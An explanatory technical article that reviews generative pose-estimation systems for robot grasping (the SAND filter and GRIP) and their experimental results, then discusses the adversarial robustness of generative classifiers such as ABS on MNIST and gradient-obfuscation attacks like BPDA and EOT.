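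Without a threshold, the detector produces many false positives. When Liu and colleagues tested the SAND filter for their can-grasping robot, the filter's detector had a mean average precision of 0.296, compared with 0.926 for the thresholded Faster R-CNN built on the same type of network. They reduced the false positives by adding mistaken detections to the training data as negative examples, but many remained. These are acceptable because the second stage can reject them, whereas it can't recover a box that the detector missed.

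The SAND filter distributes 625 samples among the boxes at random, in proportion to their confidence scores, so it may keep a box but never search it. Suppose the scores for "can" add up to 20 over the whole image, and the only box around the real can has a score of 0.1. That box will receive about three samples on average, with a 4% chance of receiving none. With a score of 0.001, it would usually receive none. In practice, several overlapping boxes may cover the same object, which makes it more likely that the object receives at least one sample.

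The filter meets the condition on $q(x)$ in principle but can still miss an object because it has a limited number of samples. Failures of this general kind occurred in the robot trials, where pose estimation failed for two of 42 objects. Sui and colleagues attribute this to the detector failing to locate the object.

### Detection from colour, pose from depth

GRIP keeps the SAND filter's two stages and improves the comparison with the depth data. For an object with label $o$, Chen and colleagues want the joint probability of its pose $q$ and box $b$, given the colour image $Z_r$ and the depth image $Z_d$. They factor it as

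$$P(q, b \mid o, Z_r, Z_d) = P(q \mid b, o, Z_d)\; P(b \mid o, Z_r).$$

The first factor corresponds to the pose search and the second to the detector. The chain rule of probability gives these two factors, but both would still depend on both images. Chen and colleagues remove one image from each factor by assuming conditional independence. They assume that the colour image adds nothing about the pose once the box, label and depth image are known, and that the depth image adds nothing about the box once the label and colour image are known.

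Neither assumption is strictly true. The front and back of a cracker box have the same shape but different printing, so only the colour image can distinguish them. GRIP can't tell whether such a box is facing backwards. Its benchmark scores don't reflect this because Chen and colleagues evaluate the cracker box with ADD-S, which ignores the difference. This doesn't matter if the robot only has to lift the box, but a robot that stocks shelves may need to turn the front outwards. Depth could also help with detection, for example by showing that a can pictured on a poster is flat.

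The assumption partly separates errors in the boxes from errors in the pose score. Switching off the lights spoils the colour image and therefore the boxes, but the pose score depends mostly on depth, which darkness affects much less.

### One round of the search

GRIP looks for one object at a time. For the can, it proceeds as follows:

1. It draws 625 boxes at random, with repetition, so that a box with a higher confidence score comes up more often.
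2. For each draw, it places a pose hypothesis at random in the region of space that the box covers.
3. A graphics engine renders the can's 3D model in each of these poses and computes the depth of the nearest surface at every pixel.
4. GRIP compares the rendered points with the measured ones and gives each hypothesis a weight.
5. It draws a new set of 625 hypotheses from the old set, in proportion to their weights. Good hypotheses leave several copies, and poor ones tend to disappear.
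6. It shifts and turns each copy by a small random amount, and also moves the boxes at random within the image.

GRIP then returns to the third step with the new set. It stops when the best weight reaches 0.9 or after 400 rounds.

In the fourth step, a rendered point counts as a match, or inlier, if it lies within 5 mm of the measured point at the same pixel. This is simpler to check than it may seem. Both points lie on the same line of sight from the camera, so, as Liu, Calderoni and Bahar (2020), in *Hardware Acceleration of Monte-Carlo Sampling for Energy Efficient Robust Robot Manipulation*, note, the distance between them is proportional to the difference in depth. Written out for a pixel $(u, v)$, with measured depth $z$ and rendered depth $z'$,

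$$\lVert p - p' \rVert = |z - z'|\,\sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{u - C_x}{f_x}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{v - C_y}{f_y}\right)^2},$$

where $C_x, C_y$ is the centre of the image and $f_x, f_y$ are the focal lengths in pixels. With a focal length of 600 pixels and an image of 640 × 480 pixels, the square root rises from 1 at the centre to about 1.2 in the corners. Liu, Calderoni and Bahar therefore replaced the distance calculation with a subtraction of depths in their hardware version.

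GRIP compares its hypotheses with the same image in every round, whereas an ordinary particle filter uses each image only once. McKenna and Nait-Charif (2007) proposed this technique, called iterated likelihood weighting, in *Tracking human motion using auxiliary particle filters and iterated likelihood weighting*. They used it to follow people in video, where guesses based on the previous frame were often poor. GRIP's starting guesses are also poor because they come from an unreliable detector.

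Each round of the search counts the evidence from the same image again, so the samples end up closer together than a single image can justify. A tight final cluster of samples means that GRIP has converged on a pose, but it is not a good measure of how likely the pose is to be correct.

### How GRIP scores a hypothesis

The SAND filter's weight had three parts: the share of the measured points in the box that the rendered object matched, the share of the rendered points that had a match, and the detector's confidence. GRIP uses five:

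$$W = 0.1\,w_{box} + 0.1\,I_b + 0.3\,I_r + 0.25\,I_e + 0.25\,I_p .$$

The first term, $w_{box}$, is the detector's confidence in the box. $I_b$ is the share of rendered points inside the box that match the measured depth, and it is zero if the rendered object lies entirely outside the box. $I_r$ is the same share for the whole rendered object. GRIP uses both because a box often cuts off part of an object, and a pose that fits well inside the box may fit badly outside it.

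The last two terms are also shares of matching points, but $I_e$ counts only points on edges and $I_p$ only points on smooth surfaces. They are sensitive to errors that tend to have little effect on a plain count of matching points. Suppose a cereal box 16 cm wide directly faces the camera, and a hypothesis places it 2 cm too far to the left. Seven-eighths of the rendered points still fall on the flat front of the box at the right depth, so $I_r$ is still 0.88. But the rendered left and right edges no longer coincide with the measured ones, so $I_e$ is much lower.

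To find edges, GRIP adds up the displacements from each point $p$ to its neighbours $N(p)$ and scales the result:

$$c(p) = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_{p' \in N(p)} (p' - p) \big\rVert}{|N(p)|\;\lVert p \rVert}.$$

On a flat surface, displacements in opposite directions cancel, so $c$ is close to zero. If a point lies on the outline of a can 1 m from the camera, and three of its eight neighbours lie on a wall 10 cm further back, the displacements add up to about 30 cm and $c$ is about 0.04. GRIP classes a point as an edge if $c$ is at least about 0.004. It also limits the number of points it takes from each small patch of the image, so that well-measured areas don't dominate.

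Chen and colleagues gave only 20% of the weight to the two terms that depend on the box because their detector, like the SAND filter's, was inaccurate by the usual measure. In their tests, performance depended on how they split the weight between these two terms and the three geometric ones, but not much on the split within each group. They recommend giving the boxes more weight when the detector is better. This advice is a problem for security, because a detector that is accurate under normal conditions would be given more weight, and an attack on it would then do more damage.

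Because $W$ is a sum and not a product like the posterior in Bayes' rule, a detector confidence of zero lowers $W$ by only 0.1 and doesn't rule out the hypothesis. However, the confidence counts twice, because it also determines how many samples start in the box.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot is looking for the can. The detector assigns a confidence of 0.9 to a box around a bottle of bleach, and only 0.1 to a box around the real can, which is in shadow. One hypothesis places the can where the bleach is, and another places it in nearly its true pose. The values in this example are invented.

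| Term | Weight | Hypothesis at the bleach | Hypothesis at the can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's confidence, $w_{box}$ | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Match inside the box, $I_b$ | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Match over the whole object, $I_r$ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Matching edges, $I_e$ | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Matching smooth surfaces, $I_p$ | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| **Total, $W$** | | **0.31** | **0.84** |

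For the false hypothesis the sum is 0.09 + 0.03 + 0.09 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.31, and for the true one it is 0.01 + 0.095 + 0.285 + 0.225 + 0.225 = 0.84. The detector's confidence favours the bleach by only 0.08, while the geometric terms favour the true object by 0.61. If the other four weights keep their proportions, the false hypothesis scores higher only when the detector's confidence has more than 46% of the total weight.

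Resampling then turns this difference in weight into a difference in the number of samples. Each round multiplies the ratio of true to false samples by 0.84/0.31, or about 2.7. If 619 samples start out like the false hypothesis and six like the true one, about 59% are at the can after five rounds and more than 99% after ten.

A real search is harder than this because samples that start in the right box usually have the wrong position or rotation. Their weights are low at first, and the random shifts have to bring one of them close to the true pose. A small group of samples can also disappear by chance. If only one of the 625 samples were at the can, it would have about a 7% chance of leaving no copies in the first round.

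### When the search narrows

The random shifts have to be large at first, so that the samples can reach the object, and small later, so that they can settle on an accurate pose. GRIP starts with a standard deviation of 7 cm for position and 0.3 radians, about 17°, for rotation. It then multiplies both by a factor that depends on $W^*$, the highest weight in the current round:

$$\lambda = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } W^* < 0.6,\\[2pt] \left(\dfrac{1 - W^*}{0.4}\right)^5 & \text{if } W^* \ge 0.6. \end{cases}$$

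When the samples have found only the false hypothesis, which has a weight of 0.31, the shifts keep their full size and the samples continue to explore. At a weight of 0.7, the shifts are scaled by a factor of 0.24, to about 1.7 cm and 4°. Once a sample reaches the true hypothesis, with a weight of 0.84, the factor falls to $(0.16/0.4)^5 = 0.4^5$, or about 0.01, and the shifts shrink to about 0.7 mm and 0.2°.

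The search continues at a weight of 0.84 because the stopping threshold is 0.9. That threshold is hard to reach when the detector gives the object's box a low confidence. With a confidence of 0.1, a perfect match in the other four terms gives a weight of only 0.91, so those terms would have to average about 0.99 to reach the threshold. GRIP will probably run all 400 rounds unless the sample switches to a box with a higher confidence, although it makes little progress in the later rounds.

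A more serious weakness of the rule is that the factor comes from the best sample but applies to all of them. If a wrong pose is the first to score 0.84, the search also stops exploring elsewhere in the scene and may never find the right pose. Objects with similar shapes make this more likely. In one cluttered scene, GRIP's search for a large clamp ended on an extra-large clamp, which has the same colour and shape and is only slightly bigger.

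Heavy occlusion causes the opposite problem. If other objects hide half the can, the true pose matches only about half of the rendered points, because the camera measures the nearer objects instead of the rest. If the three geometric terms are each 0.5 and both box terms are 1, $W$ is 0.6 and the shifts stay at full size, so the samples keep jumping by several centimetres in each round. With 625 samples, some will land close to the true pose, but the search can't refine them. The formula therefore works better for objects that are mostly visible, even though the system is meant for clutter.

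### What the method requires

GRIP can search only for shapes it has 3D models of. It has no model to render for an unfamiliar object, and a crushed can would match the model of an intact can less well.

Generative inference also depends on good depth data. Chen and colleagues found that it works best on large, compact objects, such as a mustard bottle or a bowl, which produce dense points. Scissors, clamps and the handle of a mug produce few points, which leaves their orientation uncertain. Depth cameras also often fail on glass and shiny metal.

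The third requirement is that the scene contains only one instance of each object. SUM assumes this, and the SAND filter and GRIP impose it by returning only the highest-scoring pose. With two identical cans on the table, the samples would probably gather around one, and the robot would have no pose estimate for the other. That may be harmless if the task is to fetch a can, but not if the robot has to avoid hitting the second one.

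GRIP must also make a firm decision about whether the object is there at all, but it postpones this until after it has used the depth data. If there is no can in the scene, the search still returns the best pose it found for one, perhaps on a similar jar. Chen and colleagues assume that objects in the scene will score much higher than absent ones.

Newer systems still have most of these requirements. *G6D* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates an object's pose without a trained network. It renders the object from 324 viewpoints in advance and matches small patterns of brightness in the camera image to these views, which yields up to 256 candidate poses. It keeps the 18 whose outlines fit best and refines them with the depth data. G6D stores the best pose from any step, whereas the SAND filter chooses from the samples in its last round and can lose a better pose found earlier.

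G6D still needs a 3D model, a depth image and a mask marking the object's pixels. Another system has to supply the mask, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that G6D can be more sensitive to mask errors than learned methods are. In this respect, G6D is closer to SUM than to GRIP. If the mask covers the bleach instead of the can, G6D has no low-confidence alternative to try.

Other researchers train networks to produce many hypotheses. According to *SE(3)-PoseFlow* (2025), networks that output a single pose are often overconfident when symmetry or occlusion leaves several poses possible. Its network instead generates a set of poses, and a robot can use the spread among them to choose a better viewpoint or a safer grasp.

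### The claims of explanation and recovery

Chen and colleagues describe generative inference as inherently explainable, general and resilient, and Brown University's *Robust and Computationally-Efficient Scene Perception* repeats the description. The case for "explainable" is fairly strong, because an engineer can draw the chosen pose over the depth image and check each of the five terms. In the example above, the numbers show that GRIP chose the true pose because of its shape, despite the detector.

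This explains the choice of pose, but not why the detector preferred the bleach. A low $I_e$ is also ambiguous, since it could result from a wrong pose, a partly hidden can or faulty depth data. Chen and colleagues argue that people can diagnose errors more easily with GRIP than with an ordinary network, but they don't test this.

Recovery from detector errors is the more important claim for a defence. In their 2018 can-grasping paper, Liu and colleagues call the second stage a recovery mechanism for both false positives and false negatives. They add that it might let robots use smaller, less accurate detectors that need less energy. The argument is more convincing for false positives, because the sampled pose has to match the depth data and usually won't if the object isn't there. A false negative is recoverable only if some samples start near the object or happen to move there. GRIP can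 find an object that the detector scored at 0.1, but its chances fall quickly as the score approaches zero.

The Brown group later presented this as an advantage over adversarial training, which requires engineers to guess the type of attack in advance. In *Hardware Acceleration of Robot Scene Perception Algorithms*, Liu, Derman and colleagues (2020) argue that their approach is inherently more robust to unknown attacks because the generative stage, not the neural network, makes the final decision. They add that this robustness requires the likelihood to contain a suitable model. GRIP's likelihood mainly compares shapes with measured depths, so an object shaped like the can would score almost as well as the can itself.

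## How well did generative inference do in its robot experiments?

On average, the SAND filter and GRIP estimated poses more accurately than the systems their developers compared them with. But GRIP lost at least as much accuracy as its main competitor when conditions got worse, and its lead came from only about half of the test objects.

### The SAND filter against a standard detector

Sui and colleagues first compared the SAND filter with the baseline pipeline of Faster R-CNN and ICP on images of a cluttered table with 15 kinds of household objects. They used 30 of the 58 images for training and tuning and the other 28 for the test. The SAND filter estimated more than 60% of poses to within 2 cm, far more than the baseline did. But Sui and colleagues started ICP with every object's rotation set to zero, which they admit biased the baseline towards certain arrangements, such as objects standing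 upright. ICP only improves a starting guess, so it could easily fail on a bottle lying on its side even when the detector's box was perfect.

They also ran ICP and a method that matches points by local shape on the SAND filter's boxes. The particle search did clearly better than both, so much of the gain came from the search. They didn't try the particle search with Faster R-CNN's thresholded boxes, which would have measured how much it helps to keep the low-confidence ones.

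In nine sorting sequences, a robot had to move 42 objects from a table to the right part of a shelf. It found a pose for 40 of them, grasped 37 and placed all 37 correctly. Three of the five failures were in grasping, which the robot did without any sense of touch. There were no robot trials with the baseline.

Liu and colleagues then ran both systems with each of ten image networks as the detector. They counted a pose as correct if its average distance error was below 10 cm. The table gives six of the ten results.

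| Network | Detector mAP, baseline | Detector mAP, SAND filter | Correct poses, baseline | Correct poses, SAND filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.860 | 0.327 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
| VGG16 | 0.926 | 0.296 | 0.702 | 0.758 |
| VGG19 | 0.896 | 0.247 | 0.707 | 0.783 |
| ResNet50 | 0.919 | 0.242 | 0.692 | 0.727 |
| ResNet34 | 0.914 | 0.188 | 0.697 | 0.646 |
| ResNet152 | 0.924 | 0.217 | 0.697 | 0.682 |

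The SAND filter's final poses were correct more often than the baseline's with eight of the ten networks, and its average lead over all ten was 3.7 percentage points. The baseline did better with ResNet34 and ResNet152. With AlexNet, the oldest of these networks, the filter's poses were correct much more often even though its detector was far less precise. The published pose accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 198 objects. If that was its size, the filter got 25 more poses right with AlexNet, ten fewer with ResNet34, and three fewer with ResNet152, where the difference could easily be due to chance.

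Liu and colleagues conclude that a robot may not need an accurate detector. Their results support this for the ICP baseline, whose pose accuracy hardly changed from one network to another. The SAND filter's accuracy varied much more, from 0.646 to 0.788, and was highest with the most precise detector and lowest with the least precise. Across the ten networks, the correlation between detector precision and pose accuracy was about 0.84 for the filter and 0.50 for the baseline. Ten networks are a small sample, but the generative filter seems to have depended on its detector more than the baseline did.

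The 10 cm limit is also very loose, since 10 cm is wider than a drinks can. Liu and colleagues report that the filter was well ahead at 2 cm too, but they make that comparison only for AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50, which don't include either network with which the baseline had won.

### Four scenes with a drinks can

In trials where the robot had to move a drinks can to a tray, Liu and colleagues used VGG16 in both systems to give the baseline its best chance. Both systems recognised all four objects in a well-lit scene with little occlusion.

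In the dark scene, Faster R-CNN's only detection was a false positive. The SAND filter found three of the four objects, including the can, and missed a bottle of ranch dressing. Faster R-CNN also failed to detect the can when other objects partly hid it and when it had a brown cover. The SAND filter found the can in both of those scenes, and the robot picked it up in all three.

These were demonstrations, apparently with one scene for each condition. A robot that succeeds only 37% of the time would still get three out of three about 5% of the time. *Deep Object Pose Estimation for Semantic Robotic Grasping of Household Objects* (Tremblay, Xiang and colleagues, 2018) reported a more informative test of its pose estimator, DOPE, in which a robot tried to grasp each of five objects 12 times. The robot succeeded 10 or 11 times with four of the objects but only 7 times with a soup can, because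 the gripper came from above and had little room for error on a round object. A robot with the soup can's success rate would still get three out of three about 20% of the time.

The baseline's confidence threshold of 0.5 also matters. Liu and colleagues don't report the detector's score for the can, and if it was 0.4 in the cluttered scene, a lower threshold would have been enough to find the can.

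### GRIP's larger test

Chen and colleagues tested GRIP on 40 scenes, each with five to seven of 15 YCB objects on a table. They took seven frames of each scene: one in normal light, one in the dark, two with a single light source, and three with the objects stacked at random so that they hid one another. They mainly compared GRIP with PoseCNN, which estimates poses from colour, followed by ICP, which refines those estimates using depth.

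The scores are areas under the accuracy-threshold curve up to 4 cm. A score of 0.6078 means an average error of about 1.6 cm, counting errors above 4 cm as 4 cm. The last two columns show each method's drop in score relative to its own score in normal scenes.

| Setting | GRIP | PoseCNN with ICP | GRIP's loss | PoseCNN's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.6078 | 0.4308 | | |
| Varied lighting | 0.5285 | 0.4136 | 13% | 4% |
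| Occlusion | 0.4992 | 0.3556 | 18% | 17% |

GRIP was more accurate than PoseCNN in all three settings, but its accuracy fell about as much under occlusion and considerably more when the lighting changed. Chen and colleagues don't explain the drop in poor light. The likely cause is the detector, which works from the colour image alone and determines where the search starts.

GRIP's relative gain was 41% in normal scenes, 40% under occlusion and 28% in varied lighting. Brown University describes the result as an improvement of up to 40%, "especially in dark or occluded environments". The figure is right, but the gain was no larger under occlusion or varied lighting than in normal scenes.

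The averages also don't show that results differed between two groups of objects. Chen and colleagues scored eight objects with the more lenient ADD-S and the other seven with ADD. The averages of their published scores within each group are as follows.

| Objects | Method | Normal | Varied lighting | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight scored with ADD-S | GRIP | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| | PoseCNN with ICP | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
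| Seven scored with ADD | GRIP | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| | PoseCNN with ICP | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Nearly all of GRIP's lead comes from the first group, which was three cans, a cracker box, a mustard bottle, a bowl, a marker and a foam brick. The two methods did about equally poorly on the second group. The lead is still useful when a robot only has to lift an object, but there is no sign that GRIP was better at finding an object's full orientation when that mattered.

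The comparison with DOPE covers only four objects, all scored with ADD-S. GRIP was again more accurate in every condition, averaging 0.85 to DOPE's 0.63 in normal scenes, 0.74 to 0.54 in varied lighting, and 0.76 to 0.61 under occlusion. DOPE's average fell slightly more than GRIP's when the lighting changed (15% against 13%) but less under occlusion (4% against 11%).

Chen and colleagues also used GRIP on a robot, including to pack groceries, but they show this only in a video and give no success rates. The paper opens with a picture of the robot grasping a potted meat can in the dark. In the systematic test, the score for that can fell from 0.82 in normal light to 0.50 in varied lighting, one of the largest drops of any object.

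### Mugs, scissors, pitchers and clamps

GRIP did worse than PoseCNN on four objects in normal scenes:

| Object | GRIP | PoseCNN with ICP |
|---|---|---|
| Scissors | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Extra-large clamp | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Mug | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Pitcher | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Each object appeared in only about 16 scenes on average, so small differences between these scores mean little. But the gap for the scissors is large, and it grew in varied lighting, where GRIP scored 0.16 and PoseCNN 0.58. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the sparse depth data from thin parts. A colour image can still show the outline of the scissors clearly.

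The same explanation applies to the mug, whose orientation depends on its handle. If the estimated pose of a mug with a 4 cm radius puts the handle 60° from its true direction, most points on the mug's side are about 4 cm from where they should be. That pose scores close to zero, although a gripper might still pick the mug up by the rim.

Chen and colleagues give no reason for the pitcher's low score. The pitcher is large and solid, so a shortage of points is unlikely to be the cause. GRIP may have usually found the round body but not the direction of the handle. The body alone can match most of the depth data, and GRIP makes its random shifts smaller as the match improves, which would leave little movement for turning the handle into place. The 4 cm limit is also stricter for wide objects, since a rotation error of 39° is enough to reach it at a radius of 6 cm.

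GRIP also confused the two near-identical clamps, and *PoseCNN* reports the same confusion on its own test set. GRIP searches for each object separately, so it can assign both labels to one clamp. The scoring probably made both methods look worse than they were, because Chen and colleagues used ADD for the clamps. ADD counts an estimate that is half a turn out as an error, but *PoseCNN* treats the large clamp as symmetric, so such an estimate fits its shape equally well.

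### How fair was the comparison?

The comparison with DOPE was unequal because GRIP measures an object's distance, whereas DOPE has to infer it from the object's apparent size in a single colour image. The result therefore doesn't show that generative inference beats a neural network given the same data.

PoseCNN is a closer match because its ICP step uses the depth image and the same kind of 3D models as GRIP, and tries several starting poses near the network's estimate. But ICP can't move far from that estimate, while GRIP compares up to 250,000 poses per object (625 samples in each of 400 rounds).

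GRIP needed much less training data than PoseCNN or DOPE. Chen and colleagues trained its detector on 2,500 frames from the YCB-Video dataset. PoseCNN learned from 80 of the dataset's 92 videos plus 80,000 synthetic images, and DOPE from roughly 60,000 synthetic images per object plus another 60,000 shared by all objects. This is an advantage because labelling poses by hand is slow.

A bigger problem is that PoseCNN performed far below its usual level even in the normal scenes. Its published scores use a limit of 10 cm instead of 4 cm, but it is possible to work out a minimum for the stricter limit. If $A_{10}$ is the score with the 10 cm limit, the average error, with larger errors counted as 10 cm, is $10(1 - A_{10})$ cm. Counting larger errors as 4 cm can only reduce that average, so the score with the 4 cm limit is at least

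$$1 - \frac{10\,(1 - A_{10})}{4} = 1 - 2.5\,(1 - A_{10}).$$

On its own test set, PoseCNN with ICP scored 0.967 for the pitcher, which means at least 0.92 with the 4 cm limit. It scored 0.24 for the pitcher in the normal scenes of Chen and colleagues. Averaged over all 15 objects, with the same choice of ADD or ADD-S for each, it would score at least 0.68 on its own test set, compared with 0.43 in their scenes.

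PoseCNN had therefore probably lost a third or more of its accuracy even with the lights on. The camera may be part of the reason. Tremblay and colleagues argue that networks which output a pose directly learn the optics of the camera used in training, and make more errors with a different one. They also found that PoseCNN struggled with their own camera and lighting, although they were comparing it with their own system.

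GRIP's detector had also learned from YCB-Video, so it counts in GRIP's favour that it still scored 0.61 after the change of camera and surroundings. PoseCNN's loss of only 4% in varied lighting is weak evidence that it is robust, because many of its estimates were already wrong in normal light.

GRIP gives shape 80% of the weight and the detector 20%. Chen and colleagues found by experiment that this split affected performance, but they don't say which images they used. If the test scenes were among them, GRIP's scores are somewhat too high.

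### Newer pose estimators in the dark

The two competitors date from 2017 and 2018. In *SenseShift6D*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested several newer estimators on six household objects in a darkroom with adjustable lamps. FoundationPose, which can estimate the pose of objects it was not trained on, fell from 67.7 out of 100 at 50% brightness to 61.1 at 5%. HiPose, which learns specific objects from both colour and depth, fell from 81.2 to 49.4.

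These losses of 10% and 39% are not directly comparable with GRIP's 13%. Each scene held a single object, and Han and colleagues gave FoundationPose the object's true outline, so it could not fail at the detection step that GRIP is meant to correct. But the results show that depth data alone don't protect a network from darkness. HiPose's score for a toy duck fell from 86.8 to 5.9, while its score for a spray bottle hardly changed.

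At 5% brightness, a single better camera setting, chosen in hindsight, raised HiPose's score from 49.4 to 76.4. Training on images taken under many lighting and camera settings also helped. For a robot that only has to work in dim rooms, either change may be easier than adding a generative search.

Occlusion can still mislead newer systems. In *You Only Touch Once*, Ye, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested FoundationPose with a hand covering more than half of the object. In their example with a drill, the estimated pose drifted onto whatever hid the drill or settled on a wrong viewpoint. They tested only four objects, and their solution is to estimate the pose by touch.

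### No test with an optimised perturbation

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues optimised a perturbation against any of the systems they tested. Liu and colleagues describe the SAND filter as less prone to mistakes "from conditions that mimic adversarial attacks", and leave a thorough study of attack strategies to future work. Chen and colleagues go further and expect their approach to guard against broad categories of attack, but they test it only against lighting and clutter.

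Dim light and a brown cover also favour a system that relies on depth, because they spoil the colour image but leave the object's measured shape almost intact. The occluded scenes removed depth data as well, and GRIP's accuracy fell further in them. An optimised patch could make the detector highly confident about the wrong part of the table, but neither group designed a scene to do that.

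## Does generative recognition resist an attacker who targets it?

On handwritten digits, one generative classifier withstood some kinds of perturbation much better than ordinary networks. A well-known attempt to extend this to photographs failed once other researchers attacked a vulnerable part of the system. GRIP combines a generative search with an ordinary detector, so both results are relevant to it.

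### Why a wrong explanation should cost the attacker more

A generative classifier has to account for the whole image, not just the few features that separate one label from another. To make it label a 7 as a 1, an attacker should have to remove most of the 7's horizontal bar, and by then a person would probably see a 1 too.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a classifier on this idea and called it analysis by synthesis (ABS). It has a separate generative model for each of the ten digits. Each model is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to produce images from a short list of numbers $z$, known as latent variables. For a new image $x$ and each digit $c$, ABS looks for the $z$ whose generated image $G_c(z)$ explains $x$ best. Up to a constant, the digit's score is

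$$\ell_c(x) = \max_z \left[-\frac{\lVert G_c(z) - x\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2} - K(z)\right].$$

Here $\sigma$ sets how much mismatch the model allows, and $K(z)$ penalizes unusual values of $z$. The model chooses the digit with the highest score.

An autoencoder also contains an encoder, which could estimate $z$ in one step. Schott and colleagues used the encoder only for training, because an attacker could manipulate its output like that of any other network. At test time, ABS tries 8,000 random values of $z$ for each digit and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps.

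The score makes it possible to estimate how large a successful perturbation must be. The argument is simplest without the penalty $K$. Let $d_y$ be the distance from the image to the closest image that the correct digit's model can produce, and $d_c$ the same distance for the closest rival digit. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can increase the first distance to at most $d_y + \epsilon$ and reduce the second to no less than $d_c - \epsilon$. The label can't change until these are equal, so the attacker needs

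$$\epsilon \ge \frac{d_c - d_y}{2}.$$

If a 7 is 3 units from the best generated 7 and 5 units from the best generated 1, no perturbation smaller than 1 unit can cause it to be classified as a 1. This simple argument doesn't apply to an ordinary network, because its score can change abruptly over a short distance.

With the penalty included, the average bound over the test images was 0.690, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An earlier network with this kind of guarantee reached 0.48. The ABS bound is an estimate because it assumes that the search found the closest image each model can produce. If the search missed a closer image of a rival digit, the true bound would be lower.

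### Results on handwritten digits

Schott and colleagues used many methods to attack ABS and several other classifiers, and counted an image as correct only if every attack failed. The table gives the percentage of correct images under three limits on the attacker. "Rounded pixels" means the system turns every pixel fully black or white before classifying the image.

| Classifier | No attack | Overall distance up to 1.5 | Every pixel by up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels by any amount |
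|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 98.5 | 3 | 64 | 38 |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8 | 35 | 88 | 0 |
| ABS | 99.0 | 80 | 8 | 78 |
| ABS, rounded pixels | 99.0 | 39 | 77 | 82 |

ABS did far better than the other networks when attacks were limited by overall distance from the original image or by the number of pixels changed. The adversarially trained network was best only against the type of change used in its training, and altering a dozen pixels could defeat it on every image.

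ABS almost always failed when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3, as expected from the bound. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so such a change can move it an overall distance of $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$, while a distance of 2.3 was enough to defeat ABS on half the images. Rounding raised ABS's accuracy from 8% to 77%, but it also raised the ordinary network's from 0% to 64%, so most of the resistance to this kind of change comes from rounding. Rounding works here because nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, so it would do little for a colour photograph of a table.

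The successful attacks on ABS also looked different, with many of the altered digits resembling something between the old digit and the new one, as the argument predicts. Schott and colleagues also started from random noise and optimised it for each model to classify as a 1. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks labelled unrecognisable images as 1s with over 90% confidence, but ABS did not classify such images with high confidence.

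Schott and colleagues point out that ABS may have an unfair advantage, because the search for $z$ prevents an attacker from computing gradients in the usual way. They therefore estimated gradients from the model's outputs, used attacks that need no gradients, and designed a new attack that moves the image towards the best reconstruction of a wrong digit. When the image could change by an overall distance of up to 1.5, the new attack left 85% of images correctly classified. A general attack that uses only the final label left 83%, and all the attacks together left 80%. An attack designed for ABS should be the strongest, but this one was slightly weaker than the general attack, so a better one may well exist.

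*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) was less favourable to ABS. It considers an attacker who can choose among three types of change. Against this attacker, ABS gets at most 8% of digits right and the version with rounding at most 39%, while a network adversarially trained on all three types gets 58.4%. The ABS figures come from its developers' own tests, not from new attacks, and the limits on the changes don't match exactly. But the 8% is ABS's lowest result in the table above, which applies here because the attacker can choose the type of change that ABS handles worst.

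Generative classifiers can also fail when an attacker changes the digit itself. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered digits so that people would read them differently, for example by turning a 3 into a 5. A good classifier should then change its answer too. They asked 40 people to label the altered digits and tested the models on those that people had relabelled. With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, an ordinary network matched the new human label 51% of the time, ABS 18%, and ABS with rounding 8%. All the robust models did worse than the ordinary one, so the weakness is not specific to generative classifiers. It is more surprising in their case, though, because a model that compares the whole image with each digit should detect that a 3 has become a 5.

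ABS also hasn't scaled. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, it labelled only 54% of unaltered images correctly.

### How a defence can hide its weakness

A gradient attack can fail because the model is robust or because the gradient is useless to the attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them, including two that clean images with a generative model, seemed robust at least partly because their gradients were useless. Better attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly, within the limits set by the defences' developers.

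One cause is a step that has no gradient or a misleading one, which Athalye and colleagues call a shattered gradient. Rounding is an example, because a slight change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. Suppose a defence applies such a step $g$ to the image before the classifier $f$. If $g(x)$ is close to $x$, an attacker can run the real system forwards but ignore $g$ when computing the gradient:

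$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

More generally, the attacker can replace a step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation during the backward pass, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, but following them over many steps still produces an adversarial image. Thermometer encoding, a defence that converts each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its developers' attack, but BPDA reduced that to zero.

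Randomness is the second cause. If a defence rescales the image by a random amount each time, the gradient from one run may not apply to the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws $t$ of the random step:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

An attack using expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced the accuracy of one random-rescaling defence from 32.8% to zero. The defence's developers had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible.

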